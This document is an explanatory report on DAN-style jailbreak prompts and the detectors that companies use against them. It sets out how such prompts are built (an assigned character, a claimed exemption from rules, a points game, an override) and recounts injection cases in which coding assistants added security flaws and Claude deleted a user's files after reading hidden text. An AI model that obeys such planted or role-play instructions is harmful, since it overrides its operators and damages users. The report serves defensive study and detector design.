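# Detecting DAN-style jailbreak prompts with AI security tools

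## What DAN prompts are and what a detector is asked to do

A DAN prompt is a message that tells a chatbot to play a character who has no rules. The letters stand for "Do Anything Now", the name a college student gave the character in a Reddit post in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline certain requests, and users hoped the character would answer them. DAN prompts are one kind of jailbreak, an input written to make a model produce what its safety training or its operator's rules forbid. Many later prompts use the same technique without the name, so the term "DAN-style prompt" covers any jailbreak that assigns the model a character supposedly exempt from its rules.

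Companies that put chatbots in front of customers, or connect them to email and files, want to catch DAN prompts before the model acts on them. A detector is software, separate from the main model's own refusals, that labels an input or output as an attack or as harmless. A guardrail combines a detector with a rule for what happens when the detector flags an attack. Detection is difficult mostly because anyone can reword a DAN prompt in a few minutes, so a detector that recognises only the versions its makers collected is of little use.

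### One stream of text

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text by continuing the text it receives. That text comes from several sources. The developer writes a system prompt, instructions that come before the user's text and set the model's task and limits. The user types a question. The chatbot's software may then add retrieved material, such as a web page or an email.

The model receives these messages as a single sequence, even though they appear in separate boxes on the screen. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, describes how software turns a list of messages, each labelled with a role, into one run of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), usually with special marker tokens to show who is speaking. The roles are a formatting convention that the model has learned to follow. In the guide's example, the system message tells the chatbot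 to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Both messages go into the same sequence, followed by a marker for the start of the assistant's reply, and the model continues from there, answering "none" in pirate dialect. If the programmer leaves off that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

An ordinary language model has no built-in separation between instructions and other text. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a token gets the same vector whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. The model has to work out from context whether to carry out a sentence or summarise it. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, text that makes a model follow their instructions instead of its developer's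 or user's. In direct injection the user types the text, and in indirect injection the attacker hides it in material the model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it.

Engineers have solved the same problem in older technologies. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so callers could whistle commands to the switch. The fix, in the 1980s, was to send the commands over a separate channel. Databases have an equivalent in the parameterised query, which guarantees that the database engine never runs a user's entry as a command. David C argues that language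 models have no place for such a fix, because the model only ever predicts the next token, and that prompt injection may therefore never go away the way SQL injection largely has.

Developers have tried to address the missing boundary in two ways, one of which is training. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes models trained to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the developer, the user and finally the output of tools. Extra training on simple conflicts between these sources raised a small model's score on clashes between system and user messages from 0.84 to 0.95, but its score on clashes between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. The model still fails in some cases, which a persistent attacker could find.

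Zverev and colleagues changed the model's architecture, applying a fixed rotation to the vectors of data tokens to distinguish them from instruction tokens. They then fine-tuned several open models of modest size without any safety training. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that work) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of indirect injection, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The method also requires knowing in advance which text is data. That is practical for an email assistant but much harder for a general chatbot, where the user's message usually contains both instructions and data.

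There is a theoretical argument that no such repair can be perfect. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal vectors and must guess whether each came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If the two sources are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error is

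$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of vectors have identical distributions to 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9 the observer errs 5% of the time. For raw token vectors some overlap is certain, since instructions and documents share words like "the" and "write". For the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, and that is the step a critic would go for. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and its result rules out a guarantee without estimating how often a good defence would fail. It also leaves room for controls outside the model, such as a separate program that decides which tools the model may use.

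### How DAN prompts spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. DAN's creator, a 22-year-old student who gave his name only as Walker, began testing its limits almost as soon as he heard of it, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023). He took the idea from a Reddit forum where people were getting ChatGPT to imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". His post rose to the top of the forum. Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked and suspected OpenAI of blocking it (the company declined to comment). They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Version 5.0, which added a game of points and threats to keep the chatbot in character, went viral in February 2023.

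Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compiled the fullest record of what followed in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and found 1,405 jailbreaks among them. They first saw the original DAN family on Reddit on 8 January 2023, weeks after Walker's post, so their collection misses the beginning. A month later, variants were appearing in other Reddit forums and on Discord, a chat platform whose groups are often invitation-only. Prompt-sharing websites lagged by 23 days on average, but from September 2023 they supplied more than three quarters of new jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

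Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, interviewed several people who wrote DAN prompts about their motives. Walker spent about an hour and a half on his prompt and meant the character to be neutral. He thought the restrictions were also blocking material that should have been allowed. David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, said breaking things was fun and called the model "too restrictive", but agreed that OpenAI should act responsibly. The person who wrote the viral version wanted to see whether they could get past the filters and how popular the post would be. These are the writers' own accounts, and people who copied the prompts may have had worse purposes. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, watched 92 people of varied backgrounds write jailbreaks and found that they often succeeded regardless of how much they knew about language models.

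The prompts worked well at first. Shen and colleagues tried 55 jailbreaks with forbidden questions on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and got an answer 68.5% of the time on average. An update in November 2023 cut the success rate of about 71% of the prompts to below 10%. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, success rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The models are three years old and the percentages do not carry over to present ones. Still, the experiment showed that a defence that works against known prompts can fail when they are lightly reworded, as Reddit users had already found by trial and error.

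### Refusals, content filters and attack detectors

People often use the word "filter" for three different things. One is the model's own refusals, which come from its training. In the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe partial answer. These refusals involve no separate component, and a DAN prompt is an attempt to talk the model out of them.

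A content filter is a separate program that classifies text by subject. For example, Meta's Llama Guard 4 labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe and, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, lists the categories that an unsafe text violates. An attack detector classifies text by the effect it is meant to have on the model. Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields, an attack detector, says the classes it recognises include role-play as a persona without the system's limits and attempts to change the system's rules.

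A harmless example, adapted from OpenAI's work on ranking instructions, shows how a content filter, an attack detector and the model itself differ. A developer tells a maths tutor to help students without giving away answers. Suppose a student asks the tutor to play a character who has no teaching rules and hands out solutions, then asks for the solution of x² + 2x + 1 = 0. A content filter lets the message through because the only subject matter is algebra. An attack detector should flag it because it uses the character to try to cancel the developer's instruction. The model, if its training works, follows that instruction and suggests factoring the equation. If the student simply begs for the answer without setting up a character, the detector should not flag the message, because the student hasn't tried to change the rules, but the model should still withhold the answer.

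A content filter is therefore not a DAN detector. Shen and colleagues tested three external safeguards from 2023 against their jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation service, a content filter, lowered the attack success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* presents the company's later detector as a complement to model training and content filters, aimed at prompts such as DAN that people design to get past both.

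Role-play requests are usually innocent, which makes it harder to detect jailbreaks that use role-play. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks landed near ordinary requests for games and stories in which ChatGPT plays a character. A detector has to distinguish a prompt that asks ChatGPT to play a pirate from one that asks it to play a pirate exempt from its rules, even though the two prompts may share nearly all their words.

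### Measuring a detector

Detectors usually return a score. In the example that accompanies Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit demand to drop all previous instructions scores 1.000. Many messages are less clear-cut, so the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the detector treats an input as an attack.

Take an invented test set of 10 attacks and 90 harmless prompts. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags by mistake. The same detector might give these results at two thresholds:

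| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 60% | about 1% |

The stricter threshold flags eight fewer harmless prompts but misses two more attacks. At the looser threshold, the detector raises 17 alarms, and 9 of them are false. More than half the alarms are wrong even though the detector errs on only one harmless prompt in ten, because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. Attacks are probably even rarer in most live services than in this toy set.

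Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt. Ten attacks and 90 harmless prompts make 900 pairs, so if the attack has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but two detectors with an AUC of 0.90 can catch very different shares of attacks when an operator requires a false positive rate of 1%.

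The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden answer or action from the whole system, including the model. Suppose 4 of the 10 attacks would work on the unprotected model, a rate of 40%. At the 0.5 threshold, the detector blocks 8 attacks and misses 2. If both missed attacks are among the 4 that work, the rate falls only to 20%, so a detector that catches 80% of attacks stops only half of the successful ones. This could realistically happen because attackers keep and share prompts that get through.

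### The decisions a company faces

A company that wants to use a detector must first specify which attack it should detect, since a user's role-play prompt and an instruction hidden in a CV reach the model by different routes and require different examples for training and testing. It can then decide which texts the detector will check and at what point, and after that choose a method. Some detectors classify the wording of the prompt, while others use a language model's judgement or signals from inside the model. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk.

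After choosing a method, the company sets the threshold, ideally on its own traffic, and tests the detector on attacks worded differently from those its makers trained it on. It then has to keep logs, review alarms and update the detector as the prompts change. Failed attempts are also worth reviewing, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right, and the early ones may be the easiest to catch.

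## Deciding which kind of attack a DAN-style prompt is

The main published classifications agree that a DAN-style prompt is a jailbreak, but disagree about whether it is also a prompt injection. This affects buyers because security companies sell detectors under both names, and a detector for one kind of attack may have had few examples of the other in its training data.

When a user types a DAN prompt into a company's chatbot to get around the model's safety training, the prompt is a jailbreak. If the user also wants to override the developer's instructions, it is a direct injection as well. A DAN prompt is an indirect injection only when someone else has planted it in content the chatbot reads.

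### Where the classifications put DAN

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks prompt injection first in its list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines it broadly as any case in which a user's prompt changes the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, even if no human could see the text. As Real Python reports, OWASP considers a jailbreak to be a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Under these definitions, a DAN prompt is both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

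OWASP nevertheless recommends different remedies for prompt injection and jailbreaking. According to the Japanese translation of its entry, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A company that rents its model from a supplier can rewrite its own system prompt, but it usually has to wait for the supplier to retrain the model. OWASP published a new edition of the list on 4 August 2026, and prompt injection is still first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). A buyer who sees "LLM01" on a product page should therefore ask which edition the seller means.

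In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack a "direct prompting attack" when the attacker is the system's main user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. A direct prompt injection is a direct prompting attack in which the user's instructions are combined with more trusted ones, such as those in the system prompt. The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other.

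NIST names DAN as an example of role-play, which it classes among attacks that exploit "competing objectives". These attacks set one thing the model has learned, such as following the user's instructions, against another, such as refusing dangerous requests. NIST's definition of a jailbreak covers attempts to get around an operator's rules in the system prompt as well as restrictions from safety training. It defines a jailbreak as something the main user does, but later lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection, where the attacker is a third party.

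MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has separate entries for jailbreaks and prompt injection in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* lists nine common strategies for writing a jailbreak, including switching the model's persona and overriding its earlier instructions. It also notes that people often publish jailbreaks known to work. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *LLM Jailbreak*, shows that the source cited for this is a public repository of DAN prompts.

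The other entry, MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, covers direct injection, indirect injection and a triggered kind, which a user's action or a system event sets off. A DAN prompt fits here too, because the definition in MITRE's *Direct* includes a user who wants to misuse the model to produce harmful content. One DAN prompt can therefore fall under two ATLAS entries of equal rank. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, by the security company Pillar Security, claims that ATLAS classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but the entries don't support this. MITRE's idea of a jailbreak even includes changing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it stops refusing, which involves no prompt.

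Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish the two attacks by their target. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model itself, while prompt injection attacks an application and works because the application joins untrusted user input to the developer's trusted prompt. Willison says that without this joining of trusted and untrusted text, there is no prompt injection. He named it after SQL injection, which relies on the same kind of joining.

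Sander Schulhoff, who runs a large prompt-hacking competition, used to think of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, he explains that an online discussion with Willison and others changed his mind, and he now gives the DAN prompt as his example of jailbreaking.

### Whether to merge the two

The best reason to merge the categories is that both attacks exploit the lack of a boundary between instructions and other text. Pillar Security argues for separate terms but grants that there is some logic to grouping attacks that all work through crafted inputs. OWASP's scheme is also consistent, because its definition of prompt injection is broad enough to include every jailbreak typed into a chatbot.

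Willison's scheme is more informative but harder to apply. If a researcher sends a DAN prompt to a model with no system prompt and asks for something that safety training forbids, the attack is only a jailbreak, because there is no trusted text to override. The student who invents a character to get round the maths tutor's rule against giving away answers isn't asking for anything safety training forbids. The student is attacking only the developer's prompt, so by Willison's definitions this is a prompt injection. NIST would still call it a jailbreak, since the developer's rule restricts output.

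The researcher and the student might use almost the same words. The two cases differ in what was already in the model's input and in what the sender wanted. A detector that receives only the message has neither piece of information, so its label of "jailbreak" or "injection" describes the style of the wording. That can be useful, but an operator shouldn't read it as a finding about the attacker's goal.

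Whether a prompt combines trusted and untrusted text also can't determine the kind of attack alone. A company's chatbot normally has a system prompt, so every message a customer types, even a question about opening hours, appears next to trusted text. Schulhoff goes further than Willison and describes jailbreaking as coercing a model "without any developer instructions". Taken literally, that would make it impossible to jailbreak a chatbot that has a system prompt, which can't be what he intends. The target of the attack is a better test, although it requires some guessing about the user's purpose.

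Prompt injection and jailbreaking often appear together. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct but notes that an injection can jailbreak a model and that jailbreaking can enable an injection. Merging the categories is reasonable when explaining why language models are vulnerable, but it hides too much from someone buying a detector, because "prompt injection" then covers both a teenager playing with DAN and a criminal planting instructions in an invoice.

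### What the collected prompts look like

The labels are easier to judge against real prompts, and the collection by Shen and colleagues is the best source of prompts from 2023. They drew their prompts from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets, and about 9% were jailbreaks. The people who posted the prompts did most of the labelling, by tagging a post "Jailbreak" or "Bypass" or by putting it in a jailbreak forum. Three people independently labelled 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts to check the labels, and they agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). The tags don't distinguish jailbreaks from injections, so a detector trained on this collection learns a category that mixes the two in the same proportion as the posts.

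Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreak prompts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores, linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5, and used an algorithm to find 131 clusters, or communities, in the resulting network. Because edit distance measures wording and ignores meaning, a DAN prompt rewritten from scratch would probably land in a different community from the original. The 131 communities may therefore share a much smaller number of ideas.

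About 91% of the communities had fewer than nine prompts, and on average these spread to two sources and lasted 42 days. Shen and colleagues looked closely at the 11 communities with nine or more, which on average reached seven sources and lasted 208 days. A detector's makers would be mistaken to collect prompts only from the popular communities, because those from the smaller ones worked nearly as well. In a test on the early GPT-3.5, 129 prompts from the smaller communities succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, about four points below prompts from the major families. Some users also kept their prompts private. Prompts in the "Anarchy" family, which push for unethical answers, took 142 days to travel from Discord to Reddit, and their writers had asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection.

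The "Basic" family contains the original DAN and its close variants. Its only strategy is to turn ChatGPT into another character and state repeatedly that the character need not follow the rules. These prompts average 426 tokens, and the researchers saw no new ones after October 2023. "Advanced" prompts average 934 tokens because they use more techniques. They tell the model to discard its earlier instructions and to make up an answer when it has none. They also announce a fictitious developer mode with extra privileges and claim that the model's knowledge is out of date.

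Other families drop or replace parts of the original DAN prompt. "Opposite" prompts set up two roles, one that answers normally and one that always contradicts the first. "Virtualization" prompts describe an imaginary world, or have the model act as a virtual machine, and put the attack inside that fiction. "Guidelines" prompts replace the supplier's instructions with a new set. Two of the latest large families appeared after May 2023 and only on the website FlowGPT. "Exception" prompts claim that the conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules, and "Narrative" prompts demand answers as a story. A detector that had learned to look for the name DAN would find little to detect in most of these prompts.

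The replies are not a dependable clue either. Shen and colleagues scored them with a toxicity-detection service, which rated as toxic over 22% of the replies to "Toxic" prompts, which demand profanity in every sentence, but only 0.01% of the replies to "Basic" prompts. A filter that looks for abusive language in the output would miss nearly everything the classic DAN prompt produced.

Length helps a little in recognizing a jailbreak. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts, but plenty of harmless prompts are long too, especially when a user pastes in a document. The average length of jailbreaks peaked in the three months of 2023 when OpenAI released updated models. Longer jailbreaks were not clearly more successful. Among the 55 prompts tested from the major families, the correlation between length and success was a weak 0.156, which could easily be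 chance (p = 0.257).

Meaning is a more promising signal, but Shen and colleagues found some reason for caution. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then compressed these to two dimensions to plot them. Jailbreaks landed so near ordinary role-play requests on the plot that the researchers concluded detectors based on meaning would have trouble telling the two apart. This is plausible, but the plot is weak evidence for it because compressing 384 dimensions to two discards a great deal of information, and groups that overlap on the plot may be separable in the full space.

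### The parts of a DAN-style prompt

Shen and colleagues picked the prompt in the "Basic" family that is closest in wording to the rest and shaded the phrases it shares with others. The user first assigns the character by telling ChatGPT to be DAN and stay in the role, and promises to point out any lapse. The user then claims the exemption by saying that DAN has escaped the usual limits on AI and need not follow OpenAI's content policy. The phrases that recur most across the family assert this freedom from rules. DAN can also supposedly browse the internet and predict the future, and it must invent information when it has none, so the user couldn't trust its answers even when the prompt worked.

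The prompt then sets up a game in which DAN loses points for each refusal and gains points for each answer given in character. The points exist only in the text, so running out of them has no effect on the model. NIST describes a related technique, refusal suppression, in which the attacker explicitly tells the model not to decline. It is hard to know how much the game contributed to the prompts' success, because Shen and colleagues tested whole prompts, not their separate parts.

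Two more parts are typical of other families. An explicit order to disregard earlier instructions appears in "Advanced" prompts, and Shen and colleagues themselves call this particular strategy prompt injection. Paired answers, one ordinary and one from the unrestricted character, are the mark of the "Opposite" family. Each part fits the classifications differently, and each has an innocent counterpart:

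| Part of the prompt | Category | Innocent use of the same device |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned character | Neither, taken alone | Asking for answers in the voice of a pirate |
| Claimed exemption from the rules | Jailbreak; also direct injection if the rules are the developer's | Writing a story about a robot that disobeys its makers |
| Override of earlier instructions | Direct injection when there is a system prompt to override | Telling the chatbot to forget the last draft and start again |
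| Invented reward or penalty | Jailbreak, when the penalty is for refusing | Keeping score in a quiz |
| Paired answers | Jailbreak, when one answer must ignore the rules | Asking for both sides of a debate |

The claimed exemption is the part of a DAN-style prompt that is closest to essential. The other parts serve to hold the model to the exemption, and without it the character is ordinary role-play, the points are a game and the paired answers are a debating exercise. People can also express the exemption in more ways than any other part, since a character may be "free" because of a developer mode, a fictional world or a special exception.

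Unlike the other parts, the override refers to something outside the message. On a bare model it has nothing to cancel, but in a customer-service chatbot it might cancel the rule against discussing refunds. So for most commercial purposes, a DAN-style prompt with an override belongs in both categories, even on Willison's definitions. A prompt that has only a character and an exemption from the model supplier's rules is just a jailbreak.

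### What the label changes for a company

With an ordinary DAN prompt, the attacker is the user. The user wants the forbidden answer, so the harm usually falls on someone else, such as the target of a scam that the model helps write, or on the company whose chatbot produced the text. NIST calls the attacker's goal misuse enablement. If the chatbot can call other software, the user may also try to manipulate those calls and damage the systems behind them.

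NIST points out that in an indirect injection, a third party carries out the attack and the main user is often the victim. The attacker doesn't need an account with the chatbot, only control over something it will read. SC Media gives the examples of an instruction hidden in a document's metadata or in a product review. When the user asks for a summary, the model carries out the hidden instruction. Warning the user or suspending their account makes sense against a DAN user, but here it would punish the wrong person.

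The two attacks also reach the model through different text. A detector that checks only what users type can catch a DAN prompt, but it can't catch an instruction hidden in a web page, which never passes through the chat box. The company has to run retrieved material through a detector as well. Whether that detector has been trained to recognise attacks in such material is a separate question.

A detector trained on one kind of attack can miss the other. Training on DAN prompts teaches it to pick out personas and claims of freedom from rules, but a planted instruction needs neither. It may be just a request to forward a file or recommend a product, which would be proper if it came from the user. PromptRiskDB records a March 2025 demonstration in which Pillar Security researchers used invisible characters to hide instructions in the configuration files of two AI coding assistants, Cursor and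 GitHub Copilot. The instructions led the assistants to add security flaws to a programmer's code. GitHub responded by adding a warning that appears when a file contains hidden text, whatever the text says.

An injection detector trained mainly on attempts to cancel earlier instructions may also have trouble with a "Basic" prompt, which can rely on the character alone. Stories and imaginary worlds could be even harder to detect because they may contain no direct command to break a rule.

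Some attacks are both jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a staged demonstration in October 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid text in a PDF file and had Anthropic's model Claude, which was operating a computer, work with the file. According to PromptRiskDB, the hidden text described the computer as a safe place to test dangerous commands, where nothing needed to be blocked, and disguised the command itself. Claude ran the command, which deleted the user's files. The attack was an indirect injection because the text came from a file, but it also used a jailbreak technique. The claim about a safe test environment served the same purpose as DAN's freedom from the rules, without asking Claude to play a character. Such attacks are a problem for any company that buys one detector for jailbreaks in the chat box and another for injections in documents.

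Pillar Security complains that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying whether they mean jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or some mixture. The complaint is fair, although Pillar sells security products and benefits when buyers doubt its rivals. Buyers can ask for separate results on DAN-style prompts typed by users, users' attempts to cancel a developer's instructions, and instructions hidden in documents or web pages. A combined score could hide a complete failure on the smallest of these three sets.

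None of this helps if the model itself has been altered. MITRE notes that people use public sites such as Hugging Face to share versions of models with the refusals trained out. If a company downloads one of these jailbroken models by mistake, it will answer a plainly worded harmful request, and an attack detector may find nothing in the request to flag. The company has to check where its model came from before installing it.

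## Placing the detector in a company's AI system

A detector can only check text that passes through it, so its position limits which attacks it can catch. A DAN prompt a customer types passes through almost every point in a company's system, but an instruction hidden in an invoice may become readable only when the company's software opens the file.

A travel agency might have a chat assistant that can look up bookings, fetch web pages and pay refunds. A customer writes that a hotel overcharged her, attaches the invoice as a PDF and asks for the difference back. The assistant has to read the invoice, fetch the hotel's terms from its website, look up the booking and, if she is right, refund the difference.

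### One request, from the browser to the reply

The customer's message starts in her browser, so the agency could build a check into its web page. This check would run first and add almost no delay, but customers could disable it in their browsers. It would also miss everything the assistant adds later. It could warn an honest customer who is about to paste in her card number, but it would do little to stop someone with a DAN prompt.

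The message then reaches the agency's gateway, a server that passes traffic on to the applications behind it. Google's detector, Model Armor, runs inside the gateway product Apigee and inspects both requests and responses without any change to the systems behind it (InfoQ, 2025). One gateway can cover many applications, including those built without security in mind. A gateway in front of the assistant handles only what the customer sends and receives, while one between the assistant and the model handles the whole prompt, including the system prompt and the invoice text, but may not be able to identify the source of each sentence. To block attacks, the gateway has to hold each message until the detector returns a result.

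The agency's programmers can also call a detector from the assistant's own code. Cisco's *AI Defense Inspection API* describes an application that sends prompts and replies to Cisco for inspection, then allows or blocks them itself. The programmers know where each piece of text came from, so they can submit the customer's message and the invoice separately and treat the results differently. Each call adds a trip over the network, and the detector won't check any step where the programmers forget to call it.

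Next the assistant sends the full prompt to the cloud service that runs the model. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, both offer detectors at this step, which receive the same input as the model but can't monitor what the assistant's tools do. *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes the filter in Bedrock, AWS's service for running models. A system prompt can look like an attack, because a developer might tell the model it is a banking assistant in the same way that a user tells it that it is a chemistry expert. AWS therefore requires programmers who call the model directly to put tags around the user's text. Without the tags, the filter does not look for prompt attacks, so a company could switch it on and get no protection against them. If the programmers tag the customer's message but not the text of the invoice, the filter doesn't check the invoice.

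Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks user prompts and documents separately. Microsoft says the document check looks for commands to falsify information, steal data, defraud the user or spread malware, among other things. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Model Armor can extract the text from PDFs and from Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, but it does not screen images inside them. A document check receives only the file, so it can't determine whether the customer wanted the assistant to follow the instructions in it. Long documents also add delay. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that sends at most 10,000 characters at a time to the Microsoft service that includes Prompt Shields, so a 60,000-character contract takes at least six calls.

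To fetch the hotel's terms, the model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, and the assistant's software carries it out. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that a detector around the model does not check the tool's inputs before the tool runs, or the web page before it enters the assistant. AWS recommends also checking incoming data before the model sees it, the inputs to each tool, and what the tool returns.

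An attack detector will find little evidence of an attack in a tool's inputs. If an attack leads the model to request a €900 refund, for example, the refund tool receives only a booking number and an amount. An ordinary rule works better here, such as capping refunds at the invoice total. AWS suggests simple local checks like this for tool inputs, and they are also fast.

The hotel's web page is a more likely place for a planted instruction, and AWS's sample code may miss it. The code submits tool results to Bedrock as output. Redpanda's gateway software uses the same service, and its documentation says that prompt-attack detection runs only on input. If that is right, the sample could catch abusive language in the hotel's terms but not a planted instruction. AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026) includes another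 example, which checks the user's message for attacks but checks the tool's result only for harmful content and personal data. Programmers who copy either example should add an attack check on tool results.

Microsoft can check tool calls and tool results too, but only in preview and only for agents built in its Foundry Agent Service. Microsoft also warns that an agent's guardrail overrides the one on its model. If the agency gives its assistant a new guardrail without a check on tool results, those results go unchecked, however strict the model's own settings are. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (June 2026) announced checks at a gateway outside the agent's code, covering the inputs and outputs of tools reached through it. The agent's programmers then don't have to write each check themselves.

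The last place for a check is the model's reply to the customer. A detector here may catch the result of an attack that earlier checks missed, but it can't undo a refund the assistant has already paid. The reply may also contain none of the attack's wording, so a content filter is often more useful here than an attack detector.

Checking the reply can add a noticeable delay. Chatbots usually display a reply as the model writes it, but when Bifrost, another gateway, uses Model Armor to check output, it holds the reply back until it is complete. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, a version that checks text in chunks became generally available in July 2026. That should shorten the wait, though the customer may see the start of a bad reply before the detector flags a later chunk.

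Input checks are probably quicker. API Evangelist's *Lakera*, an entry in a catalogue of software services, lists a response time of under 50 milliseconds for the detector Lakera Guard, a figure that presumably comes from the company. If the agency checks the message, the invoice, the inputs and results of three tools, and the reply, it runs nine checks. At 50 milliseconds each, one after another, they would add 0.45 seconds, which is tolerable when the model takes several seconds to write its reply. Detectors that use a second language model to judge the text usually take longer.

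### Customers' chats and employees' chats

A company may also want to watch what its employees type into outside chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lakera, for example, describes its product as covering employees, applications and agents. The company doesn't control the outside model or the code around it, so the detector has to run in the employee's browser, on the work laptop or on the company network. Software in the browser can read the text before encryption, while a network gateway can read it only if the company decrypts the traffic. Neither would capture what an employee types on a personal phone, or a web page that the outside chatbot fetches itself.

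A DAN prompt is a bigger problem in the travel agency's own assistant than in an outside chatbot. If it works on the agency's assistant, the assistant may say something offensive in the agency's name or misuse the refund tool. An employee who tries it on an outside chatbot is trying to break the provider's rules, and the provider has its own defences. The agency may have a disciplinary problem, but a more common worry is that staff will paste customer records into the chatbot, which requires no jailbreak. A filter for personal data is more useful for preventing that than an attack detector.

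Assistants that a company provides for its own staff fall between the two. Google Cloud usually suggests starting at medium confidence, but for Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant of this kind, it advises flagging prompt attacks only at high confidence to avoid false alarms. That seems reasonable for DAN prompts, since most employees have little reason to type one. Instructions hidden in emails and shared files are a greater danger because the employee may never see them. A Model Armor update in October 2026 was meant to improve detection in such material.

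### What the products check and return

The three big cloud companies' detectors differ more in their settings than in their stated aims. AWS gives "Do Anything Now" prompts as an example of a jailbreak, and Google Cloud listed them among the attacks its detector caught better after a September 2025 upgrade. Microsoft's role-play class also covers prompts that assign human emotions, thoughts or opinions to the chatbot. A travel agency would rarely see such prompts in honest use, but a games company whose characters have moods might get many false alarms. These are the companies' own descriptions of what their detectors look for, and they aren't evidence of how well the detectors work.

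| | Prompt Shields | Model Armor | Bedrock prompt-attack filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text checked | User prompts and documents, separately | Prompts, replies and text in documents | User input inside tags |
| Result | Detected: true or false | Match or no match at the chosen confidence level | Confidence: none, low, medium or high |
| Adjustable sensitivity | No levels listed for attacks | High, medium and above, low and above | None, low, medium, high |
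| Trial setting | Annotate, for models only | Inspect only | Detect, no action |

The "high" setting has opposite meanings in Model Armor and Bedrock. In Model Armor, it flags only text that is almost certainly an attack. In Bedrock, it is the strictest filter strength and blocks even low-confidence detections, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. An engineer who kept the setting at "high" would get many more alarms after moving from Model Armor to Bedrock, and far fewer after moving the other way.

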